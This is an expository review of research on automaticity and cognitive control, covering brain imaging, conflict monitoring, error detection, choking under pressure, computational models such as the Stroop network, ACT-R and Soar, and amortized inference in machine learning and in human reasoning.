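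Kubler, Dixon and Garavan (2006), in *Automaticity and re-establishment of executive control, an fMRI study*, measured brain activity as people practised a visual search and then had to take deliberate control of it again. They practised for about three hours, until their performance met the researchers' criteria for automaticity. Early in practice, activity was widespread across the cortex. It then fell in all the frontal areas and in the lower part of the parietal lobe. When people reasserted control, specific activity returned only in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the area just behind it, and some of the lower parietal cortex.

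The stimuli stayed the same, so unfamiliar material cannot explain the return of activity, as it could with Raichle's new list of nouns. The renewed activity also involved fewer areas than a beginner's. The other frontal areas may help people work out a new task but not be needed to take control of a familiar one, or they may have responded too weakly for the scan to detect. The result does not favour withdrawal over efficiency, since activity could rise again on either account.

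An earlier PET study found a response in the anterior cingulate, which Kubler and colleagues do not list among the reactivated areas. As Botvinick and colleagues describe it, Paus and colleagues trained people to answer three stimuli with three responses and then changed the pairings. The cingulate was more active after the change, whether people responded with eye movements, button presses or spoken words. The visual search and the new pairings may have required different kinds of control. Someone who has to give a new response to an old stimulus must hold back the response they learned first, and this kind of competition has its own line of research.

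### Competing responses

Hikosaka and Isoda (2008), in *Brain mechanisms for switching from automatic to controlled eye movements*, describe recordings from the pre-supplementary motor area of monkeys that had to replace one eye movement with another. The colour of a spot in the centre of the screen indicated which of two coloured targets the monkey should look at. The spot stayed the same colour for several trials, so the monkey came to look at that colour out of habit, and then the spot changed colour without warning.

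One group of neurons became active specifically when the monkey managed to switch. Isoda and Hikosaka (2007) also stimulated the area electrically, which replaced fast, wrong eye movements with slower, correct ones. This is much stronger evidence that the area helps to override a habit than the recordings are. A further test suggested that the area first suppresses the unwanted movement and then boosts the wanted one.

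The anatomy fits this role. According to *Exploring the Consistent Roles of Motor Areas Across Voluntary Movement and Locomotion*, the pre-supplementary motor area receives input from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex but has no direct connection to the primary motor cortex. Stimulating it during a natural arm movement typically stops the movement and redirects the arm.

In humans, *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action* describes a patient with damage to this area who had trouble inhibiting one planned movement when it competed with another. Evidence from a single patient is inconclusive, particularly as the damage may have reached the neighbouring cingulate. The monkeys' habit was also only a few trials old each time. Their results show how the brain can override a response that has become the default, but a response practised for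 20,000 trials may be harder to stop.

Before the area can help, though, the brain has to register that the default response is wrong. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that it does this by monitoring conflict, which they define as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. They measured conflict in simulated networks with a quantity called energy, which the physicist John Hopfield had introduced:

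E = −Σ aᵢaⱼwᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, which is negative if they inhibit each other. The sum runs over pairs of units. With only two responses, conflict is proportional to the product of their activations, so it is zero if only one is active and grows as both become more active.

Their main example was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. If the word "red" appears in green ink, the habit of reading interferes with naming the colour. Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)* describes a computer version of the model in which the connections from words to responses have a strength of 2.5 and those from colours only 1.5. To name the ink colour, the network needs extra input from a unit that represents the colour-naming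 task, and this input serves as control.

The two response units in this version inhibit each other with a strength of −2. If each pair counts once, conflict is twice the product of their activations. The activations below are made up to show how the measure behaves.

| State of the network | "Red" (the habit) | "Green" (correct) | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit dominates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
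| Both responses compete | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| The correct response dominates | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

In a simple model of how conflict could regulate control, the level of control on each trial is the average of the control and conflict levels on the previous trial. If control starts at 0.8, three easy trials with a conflict of 0.18 each lower it to 0.26, and one trial with a conflict of 0.72 then raises it to 0.49. In this model, control falls while a task goes smoothly and rises after a conflict, too late to help on the trial where the conflict occurred.

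People behave somewhat like this. In the Stroop task, reading interferes most on the first trial or two of a block. In a related task, people identify the central letter in a row and try to ignore the others, which distract them less when the previous trial also contained conflicting letters. Botvinick and colleagues also cite a scanning study by Carter and colleagues in which the cingulate responded more strongly to conflicting words when these were rare. The model predicts more conflict in such blocks because people were less prepared for conflicting words.

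Critics questioned whether people adjust their control after conflict, because an exact repetition of a stimulus can also speed up a response. In *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, Kerns, Cohen and colleagues removed the effect of repetitions and still found that conflict-related activity in the cingulate predicted later increases in prefrontal activity and changes in behaviour. This supports the order of events in the model, although a third process could drive both areas.

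In *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (2007), Blais, Robidoux and colleagues showed that the 2001 Stroop model cannot reproduce an effect that depends on individual words. Words that usually appear in a conflicting colour cause less interference than words that usually match their colour, even when both kinds are mixed in one list. People cannot know which kind will come next, so a general level of control set by the previous trial does not explain the difference. Blais and colleagues built a variant in which control operates on individual items. If they are right, a familiar stimulus can itself bring back the amount of control it has needed before, and recalling control is partly a learned response.

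The other problem is that, according to the report on the patient with frontal damage, no well-controlled study of brain injuries had yet convincingly linked cingulate damage to a failure of control over immediate actions. Conflict monitoring is still fairly plausible, but the evidence that it happens in the cingulate comes mostly from measuring activity there rather than disrupting it.

### Errors and the typist's hands

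People usually become more cautious after a mistake. In Donald Laming's 1968 experiments, which Botvinick and colleagues use to test their model, people judged which of two lines they had just seen. Their wrong answers tended to be fast. After an error, they responded more slowly and made fewer mistakes for the next few trials, then gradually returned to their usual speed.

Conflict could explain this without a separate mechanism for recognizing errors. Someone who answers too early is still processing the stimulus while the finger moves, so the correct response becomes active just after the wrong one, and for a moment both are active. EEG recordings show a negative wave at about this time, which peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds after the muscles start to act and probably comes from the cingulate. In one study people had to wait two seconds before responding, long enough for the conflict to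 end, and their errors produced no such wave. A mechanism that compared the response with the correct answer should still have produced one.

Skilled typists can detect an error without knowing that they made it. In 2010 Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump asked skilled typists to type words while a computer corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. When asked about errors, the typists took credit for the corrected words and accepted blame for the inserted mistakes.

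The typists, however, slowed down after real mistakes, including those that the computer had hidden, but not after the inserted ones. Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors, one based on what appears on the screen and one based on the keystrokes themselves. Jonathan Cohen, who helped develop the conflict-monitoring model, told Science News, in *The fingers don’t lie*, that many psychologists had expected several kinds of error detection but that "nobody had pinned it down".

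Slowing after an error is therefore weak evidence that deliberate control has returned. A typist's hands may slow after a mistake the typist hasn't noticed, so the correction could be part of the automatic skill. The experiment shows that an error signal can change a person's movements without leading them to reconsider what they are doing. It measured keystrokes and reports, not brain activity, so it cannot show whether the frontoparietal network took part in either kind of detection.

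### Attention to a skilled movement

Control can also return when people are asked to think about a practised movement. In Jueptner and colleagues' 1997 experiment, people practised a sequence of eight key presses until they could perform it automatically. They then had PET scans while just playing the sequence and while playing it and thinking about the next movement. Thinking about the next movement made the left dorsal prefrontal cortex and the right anterior cingulate active again, though less active than when people learned a new sequence by trial and error. This makes sense, because a learner also has to generate moves, check the outcomes and remember which ones worked.

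Paying attention to their own movements can make skilled people perform worse. In 2009 Logan and Crump told skilled typists to type only the letters that belonged to one hand. The typists became much slower and made more errors, even on words where they did not have to leave out any letters. The disruption disappeared when colours marked the same letters, so that the typists did not have to think about their hands. Apparently, skilled typists do not need to know which hand types a letter, and to find out they have to slow down enough to watch their keystrokes.

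Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr proposed in 2001 that athletes choke, or perform worse under pressure than expected for their skill, because pressure makes them monitor movements that normally run without step-by-step attention. Part of their evidence was that expert golfers remembered less about individual putts than novices did, which suggested that the experts had paid little attention to the details.

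In another experiment, people practised putting under different conditions and were then tested under pressure. They choked after ordinary practice and after practice with a second task, but not after practice in which they felt observed. If pressure harmed performance mainly by distracting people, practising with a second task should have protected them. Feeling observed during practice seems to have helped by getting people used to watching themselves.

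Pressure did not harm performance in alphabet arithmetic, the task Logan had used to study the shift from counting to memory. Beilock and Carr think this skill lacks the kind of smooth procedure that attention could disrupt. In a later study with other colleagues, however, they found that people under pressure did worse on difficult, unpractised arithmetic problems, probably because worry took up the working memory those problems need. Choking can therefore happen because people try to control a practised movement that no longer needs it, or because they have too little working memory left for a hard calculation.

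In 2002, Beilock, Carr and two colleagues compared good and poor skills in the same people by having right-footed footballers dribble a ball around a row of cones with each foot. With the right foot, experienced players did better when they had to listen for a word than when they had to notice which part of the foot touched the ball. With the left foot, they did better when they paid attention to the foot, as did novices with either foot. Comparing each experienced player's two feet rules out explanations based on personality or general ability.

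These experiments did not include brain scans, so we can only guess that the areas that became active again in Jueptner's study are the ones that disrupt a putt. But the results count against a simple version of the efficiency account. If players still controlled the skilled foot in the same way, only with less effort, a little more attention should not have made their performance worse. The harm is easier to explain if the practised movement is organized differently from the one a beginner controls step by step.

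### When control does not return

The most familiar failures are everyday slips, such as pouring milk into a guest's tea moments after hearing that the guest takes none. The psychologist James Reason asked people to keep diaries of such mistakes, and found that they tended to occur during well-practised activities in familiar places, when people had their minds on something else. The person usually knows the right action and would have chosen it if asked. Hardwick's experiment on old and new key presses showed that a similar habit may appear in the laboratory only when time is short, but preoccupation can also bring out a habit when there is plenty of time.

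The conflict measure suggests how a slip could escape notice. In the table above, conflict is 0.18 both when the correct response dominates and when the habit does, because the product of two activations does not depend on which is correct. A habit strong enough to keep the alternative almost inactive therefore produces little of the conflict that should bring control back in time, and the person may not notice the slip until the milk is in the tea.

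A strong habit can interfere even when people are trying to think carefully. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave expert chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position allowed a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Many experts found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one.

The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they already had. When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, similar players could find the short one. In a companion study, the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, although the strongest players were less affected.

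The chess experts did exert some control, because they deliberately searched for a better move, but the familiar idea seems to have biased their search. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants had a similar problem after the swap. They searched in a controlled way, but the old targets kept drawing their attention to the wrong letters. The chess players felt that they were searching freely, so they had no reason to correct the bias.

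The experts' success in the altered position, where the familiar answer was gone, shows that they had kept their ability to search despite their experience. When the familiar answer was available, they had no error to notice, because it did win the game, and probably little conflict, because they had hardly thought of the better move. The same could happen with any practised response that works but is not the best one available. A person may keep the capacity for deliberate control through years of practice and still not use it, or use it on the wrong part of the problem, because there is no sign that the habit has fallen short.

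## Simulations of how practice replaces control

Terms such as "scaffolding" describe the shift from controlled to automatic processing but don't explain how it happens. A working simulation has to specify what learns the task, what signal it learns from and what happens to the slower, controlled process.

### Stronger pathways

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built the forerunner of the Stroop network that Botvinick's group used to study conflict. Their network has one pathway for ink colours and another for words, each running from input units through intermediate units to a shared set of response units. Two more units represent the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word", and provide top-down support. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* links this kind of support to the prefrontal cortex.

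The intermediate units have a built-in inhibition of −4. The unit for a task cancels this inhibition in its own pathway, which makes the pathway sensitive to the stimulus but gives no hint about the correct response. A unit's activation depends on its net input:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input))

Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours. Afterwards, the connection from a word to its intermediate unit had a strength of 2.63, and the one from a colour had a strength of 2.20. An unattended word therefore gives a net input of 2.63 − 4 = −1.37. The formula yields these activations:

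| | Colour pathway | Word pathway |
|---|---|---|
| With support from the task unit | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Without support | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The connections from intermediate to response units are also stronger in the word pathway, so an ignored word affects the response more than an ignored colour does, which is how the network reproduces the Stroop effect. But the word pathway still depends heavily on control. To reach an activation of 0.90, its intermediate unit needs support of 3.57, compared with 4 for the colour unit. These figures understate the effect of practice because they leave out the word pathway's stronger connections to the response units. When the researchers weakened the support, the network slowed at both tasks, but more at naming colours.

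In this model, automaticity is a matter of degree and depends on the competing task. Colour naming needed more support when it competed with a word than when it competed with a shape whose name the network had barely practised. The same process can therefore look automatic against one task and controlled against another.

MacLeod and Dunbar had shown such a reversal in people. They taught participants to call four white shapes by colour names and then tested them with coloured shapes. After 72 trials per shape, colour interfered with shape naming, but shape did not interfere with colour naming. After 2,520 trials per shape, the shapes interfered strongly with colour naming, while the colours had much less effect on shape naming. The simulation reproduced this reversal but showed too little interference after 504 trials per shape, when the two tasks were about equally strong.

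The network was also much slower than people at the start of practice. To fix this, Cohen and colleagues added an indirect route to the response through a general-purpose module, setting its connections by hand so that it could name the shapes immediately. This route was slower than a trained pathway because it passed through an extra set of units. As training strengthened the direct pathway, the network relied less on the indirect one. The model that best fit the data was therefore one in which one route takes over from another, as in Logan's race between memory and calculation. The researchers did not claim that people's strategies depend on a mechanism this simple, and the model does not explain how a person sets up the indirect route after hearing the instructions.

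Cohen and colleagues counted it as a success that the network's response times followed a power law. The network did so only because it began with useful connections from the stimuli to the intermediate units. When it had to learn those as well, it improved slowly at first and then rapidly. Evans and colleagues later reanalysed practice curves and found a slow start of this kind in most of the data. This makes the power-law fit less impressive, and the version of the network that didn't follow a power law may be closer to how people learn.

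In the simulations, practice reduces the need for control, but the network does not reduce control in response. The researchers turned on the task units by hand, and nothing in the network reduces the units' activity as a pathway gets stronger. Conflict monitoring could provide this reduction, because a stronger pathway leaves less conflict between responses, which lets control decline.

### The basal ganglia as a teacher

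In the 1990 network, an error signal determines how every connection changes. A brain needs some other way for practice to strengthen the right connections. *A neurobiological theory of automaticity in perceptual categorization* (Ashby, Ennis and Spiering, 2007) proposes that one pathway trains another. Its model, SPEED (Subcortical Pathways Enable Expertise Development), covers categories that people learn by trial and error instead of by finding a rule.

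Two routes lead from the sensory areas to the premotor area that selects a response. The slower one passes through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. It learns quickly because dopamine signals whether a response was correct. The faster route runs directly through the cortex but learns slowly, by strengthening connections between cells that are active together (Hebbian learning). Early in practice, the basal ganglia produce the correct response. Each time they do, the cortical cells for the stimulus and the response are active almost together, which strengthens the direct connection between them. Eventually the direct route can produce the response without the basal ganglia.

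The cortex does not learn from reward directly. Hélie, Ell and Ashby (2014), in *Learning robust cortico-cortical associations with the basal ganglia*, explain that this is because the frontal cortex clears dopamine slowly. The striatum clears it quickly, so a burst can strengthen the connections behind one correct response and be gone before the next trial. In a hungry rat's prefrontal cortex, a single food pellet raises dopamine for about 30 minutes, during which the dopamine would also strengthen the connections behind errors.

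The mathematics of Hebbian learning shows what the cortex can pick up without a reward signal. Kovacs (2022), in *Cortex Automatizes Rules Model*, a dissertation on a related model, uses a rule of this form:

change in w = αA[B − θ]⁺(w_max − w) − αA[θ − B]⁺w

Here w is the strength of a connection, w_max is its upper limit and α is the learning rate. A and B are the activity of the sending and receiving cells over a trial, and θ is a threshold. The superscript plus means negative values count as zero. The connection strengthens when the receiving cell's activity is above the threshold and weakens when it is below it.

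Suppose the basal ganglia alone choose the response, and the receiving cell is as far above threshold when its response occurs as it is below threshold otherwise. If the response follows a stimulus on a proportion p of trials, the connection's growth and shrinkage balance when p(w_max − w) = (1 − p)w, which gives w = p × w_max. With a teacher that is right 90% of the time, the correct connection settles at 90% of its maximum. If the teacher chooses at random between two responses, both connections settle at 50%, and the cortex has learned nothing useful. The cortical route stores how often each response occurred, regardless of its value. Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2015), in *The formation of habits in the neocortex*, built this principle into a separate model, in which the cortex learns from every move, rewarded or not. When they switched off the output of the basal ganglia, the cortex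 had already learned the choices simply because the model had made them so often.

Several findings support this transfer. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* describes an experiment in which Desmurget and Turner trained monkeys on a sequence of joystick movements, then injected a drug that cut off the motor output of the basal ganglia. The drug impaired their movements, but the monkeys still knew the sequence. *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* describes an experiment by Piron and colleagues in which blocking this output spared well-learned responses but prevented new learning. Kovacs reports scans of people who practised sorting pictures over 20 sessions. Activity in the putamen, part of the striatum, tracked their accuracy early on, but by the end only activity in cortical areas did.

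Other evidence conflicts with the model. When Miyachi and colleagues injected a similar drug into the middle and rear of the putamen, monkeys lost their well-learned sequences. In the rodent experiments, animals could perform a practised movement without their motor cortex, the opposite of what SPEED would predict. Murray and Escola (2020), in *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning*, modelled motor skills with the roles reversed, so that the cortex learns quickly and control gradually passes to slower-learning circuits beneath it. Ashby, Turner and Horvitz (2010), in *Cortical and basal ganglia contributions to habit learning and automaticity*, note that transfer out of the cortex was the dominant view in the twentieth century.

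Simple movements in rodents and visual categories in people may well end up in different parts of the brain. In these models, a fast-learning system produces the right behaviour often enough for a slow-learning system to copy it. This idea is better supported than any single location for the finished skill.

SPEED also cannot explain how a person overrides an automatic response when the rule changes. A model by Chersi and colleagues can, because its prefrontal cortex can stop the basal ganglia from choosing the response. But automatic behaviour in that model still depends on the basal ganglia, which conflicts with Desmurget and Turner's result.

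### Practising a rule

In Kovacs's model, the prefrontal cortex is the teacher for tasks that people start by applying a rule they could state, such as pressing one key for steep lines and another for shallow ones. SPEED, by contrast, does not use the frontoparietal control network as its teacher.

At first, visual cortex cells that respond to a line excite the premotor cells for "steep" and "shallow" equally. The prefrontal cortex can immediately adopt the current boundary between steep and shallow, and its extra input makes the correct premotor cell more active. The connection from the visual cortex to that cell therefore strengthens faster. After enough trials, this connection can select the response before the prefrontal cortex has any influence, which gives the scaffolding account a mechanism.

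Recordings by Wallis and Miller fit the model well. After monkeys had trained for a year, many of their premotor cells responded to the current rule, on average about 100 milliseconds before similar cells in the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal cells were still active, but probably too late to choose the response. A brain scan would have shown that this control area was active, but not that its response was delayed.

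It is less clear that the monkeys, or people, had automatized a rule. *What is automatized during perceptual categorization?* (Roeder and Ashby, 2016) reports an experiment with more than 12,000 trials per person over 21 sessions. In every third session, participants switched from the main rule to a second way of sorting the same pictures, which changed the correct response for half of them. If practice links each picture to a response, people should do worse on the pictures whose response changed. If practice makes the rule itself automatic, they should do equally well on both halves, because they apply the main rule equally often to both.

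People who had learned by rule did equally well on both groups of pictures, but people who had learned categories with no simple rule did worse on the pictures that changed. Roeder and Ashby concluded that practice had made the rule automatic for the rule learners, and links between stimuli and responses automatic for the others.

Kovacs repeated the rule condition, but made both ways of sorting depend on the same feature, the width of the bars in the picture. This time, people did worse on the pictures whose response changed. In another experiment, people who had practised a rule still responded automatically when an irrelevant feature of the pictures changed, but not when the relevant feature took new values. If they had automatized a rule such as "wide bars mean A", they should have coped with new widths.

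Kovacs concludes that practice links a range of values on one feature to a movement. These links are broader than Logan's stored instances, because they don't depend on irrelevant details, but much narrower than the original rule. This also explains Roeder and Ashby's result if their two ways of sorting relied on different features, since each feature would then have its own links. The practised response matches the rule in familiar cases, but people have to go back to the rule for new ones.

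### Compiled rules and stored searches

Other simulations represent knowledge as explicit facts and if–then rules instead of connection strengths. ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed, is a general model of the mind of this kind. Niels Taatgen and Anderson gave it a learning process called production compilation, which merges two rules that fire one after the other. Suppose a child already knows that 6 + 7 = 13 and has two general rules:

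1. If the goal is to add two numbers, look up their sum in memory.
2. If memory has supplied the sum, say it.

Compilation builds the retrieved fact into a new rule, "if the goal is to add 6 and 7, say 13", which does not help with 6 + 8. A rule takes about 50 milliseconds to fire in ACT-R, so if retrieval takes 300 milliseconds, replacing the two general rules and the retrieval with the new rule cuts the time from 400 milliseconds to 50. The new rule does not take over immediately. Its estimated usefulness starts low and rises as the two general rules recreate it, so the old and new methods compete for a while.

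ACT-R's developers associate retrieval with the lateral prefrontal cortex. Compilation therefore predicts that prefrontal activity falls because the person no longer retrieves the answer. It also distinguishes two changes that the phrase "answering from memory" can obscure. The child first stops counting and only later stops retrieving the answer.

In 2016, Caitlin Tenison, Jon Fincham and Anderson published an imaging study that looked for these changes as people solved the same mathematical problems repeatedly. They used brain activity patterns to estimate how long people spent encoding, solving and responding in each trial. People first calculated the answer to a problem, then with practice retrieved it, and finally recognized the whole problem and responded directly. Most of the speed-up came from abrupt changes between these three phases, which happened at different times for different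 problems. This agrees with the sudden drops in Rickard's data and is hard to reconcile with a pathway that only gets gradually stronger. The evidence for the first change is stronger than for the second, because calculation takes long enough to leave a clear trace in the slow BOLD signal, whereas a brief retrieval may not.

Soar, a system by John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell, comes closest to turning explicit search into a learned heuristic. When its rules do not settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it, often by trying the options in a simulated version of the problem. It then traces which features of the original situation the result depended on and stores a new rule that produces the result when those features recur. This process is called chunking, though it differs from grouping digits to remember them.

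Soar might, for example, have to choose between two roads to the station while planning a route. It works out that the left road takes 12 minutes and the right road 8, and stores the rule "at this junction, if the destination is the station, turn right". Next time the rule applies, so there is no impasse and no search. If Soar assumed during the original search that both roads were open, the rule has no condition about closures, and Soar will turn right even when that road is blocked. Learning has removed the impasse that triggered the search, but Soar can still search at any junction where its rules leave the choice open, much as the chess experts could find the short win once the familiar one was gone.

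Storing every result can make a system slower. In the late 1980s, Steven Minton identified this utility problem in a planning program called PRODIGY. The program had to check at each decision whether its stored rules applied, and this took time even when they did not. He estimated the value of a rule as follows:

utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking it

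Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, and checking it takes 5 milliseconds at every decision. If it applies to 10% of decisions, it saves an average of 15 milliseconds per decision. If it applies to only 2%, it adds 1 millisecond, and a thousand such rules would add a second to every decision. Minton addressed this by discarding rules that took more time to check than they saved. Soar's researchers met the same problem with rules whose conditions could match a situation in very many ways.

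The brain compares a stimulus with many memories in parallel, so it probably avoids most of this delay. Interference between stored memories is more likely to be a problem. Whether an answer is worth storing also depends on how much work it would take to find it by search, and theories of amortized inference address this choice directly.

### Shared and separate representations

These models don't explain why people can control so few tasks at once. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues argue that the limit comes from sharing representations between tasks. Sharing speeds up learning because what a person learns in one task helps with the next. But it also lets tasks interfere with each other, so people have to use control to do them one at a time. Wards and colleagues describe difficulty with multitasking as a possible downside of being able to generalize.

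Suppose a person names the colour of an object aloud while pressing a key to show its shape. If they have also learned to name shapes and to press keys for colours, a shared representation of colour connects to both speech and the hands, as does the representation of shape. When both tasks are active, the word "red" competes with "square" for speech, and the two features compete for the keys, so the person has to suppress one task until the other is done. If they had one representation of colour for speaking and another for pressing keys, each would connect only to its own response, and the two tasks could run together.

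A simplified version of the argument quantifies this trade-off. In this version, two tasks interfere if running both at once sends information from one task's stimulus to the other's response. The number of tasks that can run at once is then the size of the largest set in which no two interfere. Suppose a network learns all N² tasks that link one of N features to one of N responses, and each representation takes k trials to learn.

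| | Representations | Trials to learn them | Tasks on different features at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | N | Nk | 1 |
| Separate | N² | N²k | N |

With two features, two responses and 500 trials per representation, shared representations take 1,000 trials to learn and separate ones take 2,000. If each task takes one second, separate representations save one second whenever a person does two tasks together, so 1,000 such occasions make up for the extra 1,000 seconds of training. With ten features and ten responses, shared representations take 5,000 trials and separate ones take 50,000. It therefore makes sense to begin with shared representations and control, and to separate only the tasks that a person often needs to combine.

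On this account, control becomes unnecessary when two tasks stop competing, even if neither pathway has become stronger. In the 1990 network, by contrast, a stronger pathway needs less support from control but interferes more with competing pathways. Garner and Dux linked a smaller loss of performance when doing two tasks at once to more distinct activity patterns for the two tasks, which supports the separation account, but Wards and colleagues did not find that link in their larger study.

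## Amortized inference and the cost of repeated computation

When tasks share a representation, people learn faster but find it harder to do the tasks at the same time. A similar trade-off arises within one task if a learner uses a single mapping to solve many problems. Amortized inference means learning such a mapping so that each problem does not have to be solved from scratch. The name comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large initial cost over the years in which it benefits. In machine learning, researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost by using a shared mapping.

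### One function for many problems

Inference here means working out the probable hidden causes of an observation. Suppose a car that won't start has either a flat battery or a broken starter motor. The chance of a flat battery is 90% if the car clicks when the driver turns the key, and 50% if it stays silent. These are posterior probabilities, written p(z|x), where x is the observation and z is the hidden cause.

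With two causes, the posterior is easy to calculate. But Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, gives the example of a scene with 26 hidden objects, each of 1,000 possible kinds. This allows 10^78 combinations, roughly as many as there are atoms in the universe. In such cases researchers choose an approximation, q(z), from a family of simpler distributions, and adjust it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. They can do so without knowing the posterior, because of this identity:

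log p(x) = L(q) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x))

L(q) = average over q of [log p(x, z) − log q(z)]

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the posterior. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two are the same. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so any change that raises L(q) lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing L(q) requires only p(x, z), the joint probability of the cause and the observation, which the model supplies.

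We can use this objective to find the best q separately for each observation, which *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) describes as computationally demanding. Amortized inference instead trains one function, q(z|x), to maximize the average L over many observations. Training takes a long time, but the function then handles a new observation in a single pass. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) compared the two methods on images in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. Finding the best q for one image took at least 1,000 optimization steps, so they did this for only 100 to 1,000 images per dataset.

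If q* is the best approximation for a particular observation, the total error has two parts:

log p(x) − L(q) = [log p(x) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains because even the best member of the family may not match the posterior. The second is the amortization gap, the accuracy lost by using one function for every problem.

Suppose a mechanic has learned only one answer for all cars that won't start. If clicking and silent cars are equally common, the shared answer with the lowest average divergence is a 75% chance of a flat battery. If nine cars in ten click, it is 88%, which is two percentage points too low for clicking cars and 38 too high for silent ones. The mechanic could give exactly the right answer for either kind of car alone, so the whole error is an amortization gap, and most of it falls on the rarer silent cars.

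Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in networks that used a simple family of approximations. The figures are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms:

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap was by far the larger of the two gaps for the hardest images. These images came from the training set, so unfamiliarity did not cause the gap. A larger network reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 nats for clothing. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible mapping generalizes worse, and that restricting it can prevent overfitting.

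Search can continue after a network has learned a mapping. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests starting from the network's answer and then refining it for each case. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* describes a similar theory of the brain, in which the step-by-step revision of a belief starts from where earlier revisions ended in similar conditions. If practice worked this way, the efficiency account would be right about control areas. They would still do the task, but would finish sooner because they started closer to the answer.

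### Reuse of earlier inferences in people

Most inference algorithms have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people reason like this. They told 146 people that an enemy was trying to bribe a hierarchy of military officers. An officer had a 70% chance of defecting if their superior defected and a 30% chance otherwise.

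In the easier question, participants judged whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what two subordinates had done. In the harder one, they judged whether the general had defected, given what those subordinates and another middle-ranking officer had done. Half saw the easier question first. The researchers put each person's answer to the easier question into the correct formula for the harder one and compared the result with the person's actual answer to the harder question. The correlation was 0.28 when the easier question came first and −0.11 when it came later. They found no reliable correlation in either group for a control question that had the same structure but no earlier answer to reuse.

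A correlation of 0.28 is small, but reuse could hardly produce a large one here. If all the observed officers have defected, the correct answers are 84% for the middle-ranking officer and 80% for the general. Someone who answers 70% to the first question and reuses that answer perfectly will answer 76% to the second. Their error shrinks from 14 points to 4, and ordinary variation in people's answers could easily hide an error that small. In a second experiment, people gave quick answers without rating their confidence. They were faster on the harder question, relative to the control question, if they had already answered the easier one.

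Dasgupta and three colleagues published a larger set of experiments in 2018, which Dasgupta's thesis also reports. Participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photo containing, for example, a table, and estimated the chance that the photo also contained an object whose name begins with C. Some versions of the question mentioned likely examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain) and others mentioned unlikely ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe). The average estimate was 50% with no examples, 59% with likely examples and 31% with unlikely ones, although all three versions ask the same thing.

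Everyone then estimated the chance of an object beginning with C or R, without being given any examples. People who had just read the unlikely examples said 46% on average, compared with 57% for those who had read none. The likely examples had a much smaller effect on this second answer, and that effect appeared in only some of the analyses.

A second experiment, with 80 people, tested whether people simply stay near the first number they give. The second question was sometimes about different letters, such as T or R, and the correlation between the two answers was then 0.15 instead of 0.41. In a third experiment, people reused more of their earlier work when the objects mentioned in the two questions tended to appear in similar scenes.

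The second experiment also tested whether people store all the possibilities they thought of or only a summary, the resulting estimate. Remembering digits during the first question should make people consider fewer possibilities and give a more biased estimate. If they reuse only the estimate, that bias should carry over more strongly. The results somewhat supported this prediction, and Dasgupta concludes that people reuse summaries. But the bias from likely examples carried over about equally whenever people had to remember the digits, so the evidence for summaries is weaker than the evidence for reuse itself.

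In Logan's theory, a stored instance helps only when the same problem recurs, whereas these participants used an answer they had just given as part of a new one. The experiments show that people save intermediate results, but because nobody practised, they don't show whether people learn a general mapping from many problems.

In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that people learn such a mapping. Because the mapping has limited capacity, it becomes most accurate for the questions people meet most often, as with the mechanic's single answer. The theory addresses the long-standing puzzle of why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some studies (base-rate neglect) and to new evidence in others (conservatism).

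Someone who has mostly met problems with prior probabilities close to 50% could ignore the priors and still do well. If their learned mapping had limited capacity, its capacity would go to the evidence, and it would do badly on a problem with a prior of 5%. Someone used to informative priors and poor evidence would make the opposite mistake and give evidence too little weight. In a new experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues controlled whether people underreacted to priors or to evidence by changing the range of questions they received. This supports the theory better than fitting it to old results does, because a fixed flaw in how people handle probabilities would not reverse with the questions.

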